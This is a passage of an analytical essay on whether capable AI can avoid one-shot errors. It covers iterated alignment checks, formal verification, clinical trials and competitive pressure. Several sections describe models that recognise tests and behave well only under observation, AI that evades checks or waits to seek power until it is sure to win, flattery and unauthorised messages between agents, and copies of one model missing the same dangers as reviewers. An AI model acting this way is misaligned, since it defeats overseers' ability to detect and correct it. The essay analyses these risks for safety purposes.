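Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to learn from failures before they become critical. It compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model, then examine it with several largely independent methods, such as studying its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring its early use. If they find a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier point in training and try again. They release the model when they no longer find such signs,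 and keep monitoring it.

The proposal assumes that known methods can catch any dangerous flaw in an AI with roughly human ability, even though nobody can prove that its training succeeded. Anthropic thinks half a dozen methods should be enough, because a deceptive AI would have to evade all of them at once.

A misaligned model is more likely to eventually pass safety checks if developers retrain and try again after each failure. Suppose there are six independent checks, each with a 50% chance of catching a misaligned model, and none ever rejects an aligned one. Any given misaligned model then has a 1 in 64 chance of passing all six. But when developers keep training until a model passes, how much they should trust that model depends on how often their training produces an aligned one.

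| Share of attempts that produce an aligned model | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 1% | 61% |

If training rarely works, most of the models that pass are misaligned and did so by chance. This calculation also assumes that the checks work equally well in every round, but Anthropic acknowledges that each round selects for models that evade them. It thinks developers might safely repeat the process thousands of times with excellent and varied checks, but that a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three checks.

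Some researchers could test the checks by building a misaligned model and trying to get it past all of them. If the model gets through, the checks are inadequate, but catching it is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Anthropic expects the plan to stop working for AIs that reason far better than people, because they might get around the checks in ways no human tester had imagined. It hopes that human-level AIs will have helped develop better methods by then. The plan is therefore more a way to reach the critical try with more help than an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, and the quality of that help depends on the checks used to approve the human-level AIs.

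### A one in nine chance

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Harms (2025) considers whether very careful developers could get further by trial and correction. He imagines an AI equivalent to a thousand brilliant people. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to accept correction, and experts monitor its thoughts, set traps for it and control how many copies run.

Harms groups Wentworth's reasons into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project. He gives 25 percent to a sudden jump in abilities, 50 percent to deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent to confusion about what the developers want. If the dangers are independent, the chance of getting past all three is

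0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3

or about 11 percent. He concludes that such a project would be reckless and would probably fail, but that nobody can know in advance that it must. These are openly rough guesses. A fourth independent danger of 50 percent would halve the result. If an AI that avoided the likeliest danger always avoided the others too, the result would rise to 30 percent.

A critic replied to Harms that training can reward a model for sounding as if it had searched its own mind for bad motives, but not for really doing so, and that faking may be easier. Harms compares the AI to an algebra student, for whom each harder exam she passes is evidence that she understands, though never proof. The comparison works better for abilities than for motives, because solving a hard equation takes some real ability, while a clever model can pass a test of its motives if it knows what the examiner wants to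 see. Harms considers this objection himself and answers that behaviour is still informative when the AI thinks nobody is watching.

### Tests that a model can recognise

His answer requires developers to observe a model without its knowledge, which is becoming harder. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. A model with this awareness could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

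Developers can sometimes interfere directly with a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of the difference between a test and a real conversation. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately but stayed below that of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ordinary test had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for that model, argues that a higher score on alignment tests does not show that a model is better aligned.

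Repeated testing should still expose a model that recognises most tests but not all. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real use, and it misclassifies one test in a hundred. It then has a 95 percent chance of misbehaving at least once in 300 independent tests. But if all 300 tests share an unrealistic detail that the model has learned to detect, it may misclassify none of them. Developers can make this less likely by taking tests from real work, as OpenAI does when it replays programming sessions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring of training and internal use, simulated deployment, and auditors who try to expose bad behaviour.

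Even a perfectly realistic test cannot give an AI a real chance to take over the world. An AI that would seek power only when it was sure to win would behave well at every earlier stage, even if it never recognised a test. The asteroid rehearsal worked because Dimorphos could not respond differently when the stakes were low. But an AI may not know exactly when it has become strong enough, so it might try too early and get caught. Carlsmith notes that people may not know either.

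The failures of 2025 and 2026 give the optimists some support. Flattery, excessive persistence and unauthorised messages between agents all became visible while people could still correct them. None of the models involved seems to have been waiting for a better opportunity. But a model that was waiting would have left no incident to report, so the record cannot rule out such models.

The best argument for closely spaced thresholds is that small increases in capability would make each stage more like the one before it. SafeOpt's cautious steps were safe only because its designers had a limit on how quickly danger could increase from one setting to the next. Nobody has measured how quickly an AI's behaviour can change as its abilities grow, so nobody yet knows how close together the thresholds need to be.

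## How many one-shot errors an AI could avoid

Suppose an AI is more capable than people, wants to help them, and uses pilots, staged rollouts, safety margins and rollbacks every time they apply. It would avoid many errors just by being consistent. Three past errors could have been prevented without discovering anything new. CrowdStrike already released its software in stages and could have done the same with its detection rules. The staff in the TGN1412 trial could have waited a day after dosing the first volunteer. NASA could have kept its original rule for certifying the Shuttle's engines.

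An AI with good intentions could still make errors, because it may not know what its decision will do. (The first critical try raises the separate question of whether its intentions are good.) Greater capability would remove some kinds of ignorance much more easily than others.

### What capability adds

A more capable AI could run more trials at lower cost, for instance by operating automated laboratories and choosing the experiments most likely to settle a question. But running trials in parallel does not make a slow harm appear sooner. If a thousand four-week trials of fialuridine had run at the same time, they would have ended before week 13, when the first patient's liver failed.

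Closer monitoring may help more, because the benefit of a small first stage depends mostly on the probability of detecting harm. An AI could read every log and complaint, and might notice harms that set off no alarm. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about software faults of this kind, which break an unwritten rule about how the program should work and which automated tools rarely detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

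Better simulations could rule out bad options before anyone tries them, but they help less when small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by less than a week.

### Proof in place of testing

For some software, an AI can replace a test with a proof, which can cover every possible input rather than only those someone has tried. Developers first state the requirement and a model of the computer in exact mathematical terms. The AI then writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this is an excellent use of language models, because the checker rejects their mistakes and the model has to try again.

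Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The operating system kernel seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of code, but experts spent 20 person-years verifying it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries, when run on a modelled computer, exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or memory error. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all.

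People still have to check what a proof assumes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine rules. A reviewer therefore has to examine roughly one line for every 250 that the checker verifies.

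Those few lines matter because a valid proof of the wrong requirement is useless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which an AI had to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement's condition could never be met, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

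The requirement can also be missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use a published method to write programs for simple coding tasks. On one set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but about 95 percent of the accepted programs included no requirement for the result. The method's example had not included one either, so the omission was hardly the model's fault. In a stricter system that tied every proof to a written specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

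A proof about the actual program could have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, but one based on the company's written definition would have missed the fault, as the automatic checker did.

Testing remains useful after a proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes having Claude attack a file-compression program whose main functions other AI agents had proved correct. More than 105 million test runs found no memory fault in the program's own code, but they found one in the underlying software that runs it, and a crash in a part that nobody had verified. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends saying which properties of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

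Many requirements are hard to state at all. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+, a popular language for describing software designs, cannot express some properties. The difficulty is greater outside software, because nobody can describe a valley's rock or a patient's liver as exactly as an engineer can describe how a processor handles each instruction.

### What capability may not add

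Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, still has to go through ordinary trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had given the first patient a dose in a phase 3 trial. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. It lasts 52 weeks because it mainly measures how much lung capacity patients lose in a year.

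The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A better AI could find patients sooner and analyse the results in minutes, but the treatment itself takes a year, so the process could be at most three or four times as fast. If half of the patients take the drug, the rule of three suggests that the trial can rule out only harms that affect more than about 1 patient in 50, however good the analysis is.

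Capability also does not supply a second climate, so even with better models an AI could not fully test solar geoengineering before using it.

A government might impose a small sanction to see how a rival reacts, but the rival could hide its real response until the stakes are higher. An AI may predict the rival better than diplomats do, but it cannot discover a decision the rival has not yet made.

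### Whether intelligence can replace experiment

Some people think intelligence can make up for most missing data. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people decoding a message from another universe that arrives so slowly that they have years to think about each picture. They work out the senders' physics from very few pictures. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He thinks even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible.

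Critics such as the blogger titotal find this implausible, since Newton's law also describes the fall and is much simpler to write down. Defenders answer that the picture shows far more than the fall, such as how light scatters from the apple's skin. They also point out that Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps not the leading one.

This last point matters for one-shot decisions, because thinking of the right theory is different from knowing that it is right. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between theories A and B like this:

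new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

If both theories predict the same evidence, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however intelligent the observer is. Relativity changes the apple's fall by about one part in a billion. Over a metre, that is roughly a nanometre, about a millionth of what one webcam pixel covers.

Intelligence helps a lot, however, when the decisive evidence already exists but nobody has understood it. Einstein supported general relativity with an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A more capable AI might well have made Sims's calculation for TGN1412 before the trial, since the data already existed. But the animal studies before the Rennes trial probably gave too weak a warning for anyone to predict which dose would injure people.

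Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took an intermediate position in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he also listed things that would hold it back, including the speed of the outside world, missing data and the unpredictability of complex systems. He thought AI would increasingly find ways around these obstacles. For example, clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs have small effects, and AI could shorten trials by designing more effective drugs.

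Statistics support Amodei about benefits, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But a larger benefit does not make it easier to find rare harms, such as the heart inflammation that the COVID-19 vaccine trial missed. Rentosertib's progress is only weak evidence against his forecast, because he was writing about AI far more capable than the systems that found the drug.

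Researchers also disagree about whether AI can produce the new theories needed. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that generative AI lacks a way to form new explanations when data are scarce. An OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture is evidence against a general lack of originality, although a mathematician can confirm a disproof without any data about the world. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose giving an AI the evidence available before a great discovery to see whether it makes the discovery. That would be a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim about hypotheses if the AI had never read about the discovery. An AI that passed might still need an experiment to learn which of its hypotheses was true.

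### Counting errors and counting losses

Suppose people would make 100 errors without the AI. In 90 of them, they could have tried the decision on a small scale first, and each of these errors causes a loss of 1. The other 10 come from decisions that could not be tried this way, and each causes a loss of 50. The total loss is 90 + 500, or 590.

If the AI catches 90 percent of the first kind of error and none of the second, it prevents 81 of the 100 errors but only 81 of the 590 units of loss, or about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

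| Assumptions | Share of the loss the AI prevents |
|---|---|
| As above | 14% |
| Each untestable error costs 500 | 2% |
| Each untestable error costs 5 | 58% |
| Only 1 of the 100 errors is untestable | 60% |
| The AI also prevents half of the untestable errors | 56% |

With the other numbers unchanged, the AI prevents more than half of the loss if an untestable error causes less than 7.2 times as much loss as an ordinary one. It also prevents more than half if it avoids at least 43 percent of the untestable errors, for instance through proof, better theory or larger safety margins. Preventing one untestable error avoids a loss of 50, while catching all nine remaining ordinary errors would avoid a loss of only 9.

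An AI could also turn an untestable decision into an ordinary one, as working outlets did at Fontenelle Dam. If it found similar protection for five of the ten untestable decisions, it would prevent 56 percent of the loss. An AI that wanted to reduce harm should therefore put much of its effort into the few decisions that it cannot test first. Owners who judged it by how many errors it caught would reward it for working on the other 90 decisions.

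### Copies that share a mistake

The count treats each error as separate, but thousands of copies of one AI may all make the same mistake. If 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 1 percent chance of choosing a harmful treatment policy, about 10 will do so, and the others can learn from them. If all 1,000 rely on copies of one model, there is a 1 percent chance that every hospital makes the error at once. The expected number of errors is the same, but people may be unable to recover if every hospital makes the error together.

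Copies of an AI are also poor at checking each other. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous plan in 10. Three reviewers whose errors are independent would all miss the same plan only 1 time in 1,000, but three copies that make the same errors would still miss 1 in 10.

The best remedy is to use varied models, but these may share some errors because they learned from the same books. If every model misses the same 2 percent of dangerous plans and their other misses are independent, three varied models will all miss just over 2 percent. That is a fifth of what the copies would miss, but twenty times what fully independent models would. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models judging specifications written by other language models missed a quarter of the failures. It therefore makes sense to add checks that don't depend on a language model's judgement, such as a proof checker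 or a physical measurement. Letting a few copies act before the rest would also keep a shared error small.

### Rivals who skip stages

An AI that waits at every stage of a rollout may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. They share it equally if they behave alike, but if only one skips the stages, it enters before the other and takes the whole market. Skipping also risks an accident, which costs the company 5 on average and everyone else much more. The table shows the first company's expected payoffs.

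| | Rival uses stages | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| First company uses stages | 50 | 0 |
| First company skips them | 95 | 45 |

The company is 45 better off skipping the stages, whatever its rival does. So both companies skip them and end up with 45 each, though they would have had 50 each if both had used them. A well-intentioned AI could explain this to its owner, but the owner might replace it with a less careful one.

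A common rule can solve the problem if the expected penalty for skipping exceeds 45. If inspectors catch half the violations, the fine must exceed 90. A capable AI could also reduce the temptation by making each stage faster. Neither remedy works on people the rule cannot reach, like the New Zealand farmers who introduced the rabbit virus after their government refused it.

### Mistaking one kind of decision for the other

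The AI also has to recognise which decisions it can safely try on a small scale. If it mistakes a one-shot decision for an ordinary one, the pilot itself may cause the disaster.

Suppose a pilot gains 2 if the decision is ordinary and loses 50 if it is not. The AI should run the pilot only if the chance of the loss is below about 4 percent. By the rule of three, it would need nearly 80 similar pilots without such a loss to be confident of that, and a truly new decision has no such record.

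Outside reviewers can help by noticing assumptions that the AI takes for granted, but they will also struggle with the hardest cases. In an essay on using AI for safety research, Carlsmith argues that people are best able to evaluate work that experiments or formal methods can check. He is less confident about conceptual work, where people can do little more than think about the answer. Judging whether a pilot could cause a catastrophe may be conceptual work of this kind, because testing the judgment would mean running the pilot.

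The AI can also decline to act when it is unsure. In this example, giving up 20 harmless pilots loses 40, which is less than the loss from one disaster. Declining is a worse choice when delay does permanent harm, as it would have in the pandemic, so the AI would have to estimate that harm too.

### Success that encourages larger steps

After a long run of successes, an AI or the people who supervise it may decide to take larger steps. This is reasonable if the successes are evidence about the larger steps, but often they are not. Suppose an AI doubles its step after every success. After ten successes, its next step is 1,024 times as large as the first and larger than all ten earlier steps combined, so its record contains no information about any step of that size.

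A well-intentioned AI might be less likely than people to relax its checks after months without a problem, since it needn't grow bored or want a promotion. But its supervisors might still relax theirs, just as NASA officials treated each flight that survived O-ring erosion as a reason to accept more erosion.

A fixed limit on each increase is the simplest protection. The AI and its supervisors could agree on it before the first success and require outside approval to raise it. They could also require an explanation of why the larger step should behave like the smaller ones, and a measurement that would show early if the explanation was wrong. If nobody can give such an explanation, the AI could stay at the current size and keep the benefits it already has. Stopping there would have given up little with an acne treatment or a new software feature, but the pressure to go further would be much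 greater if the next step promised a cure for a deadly disease.
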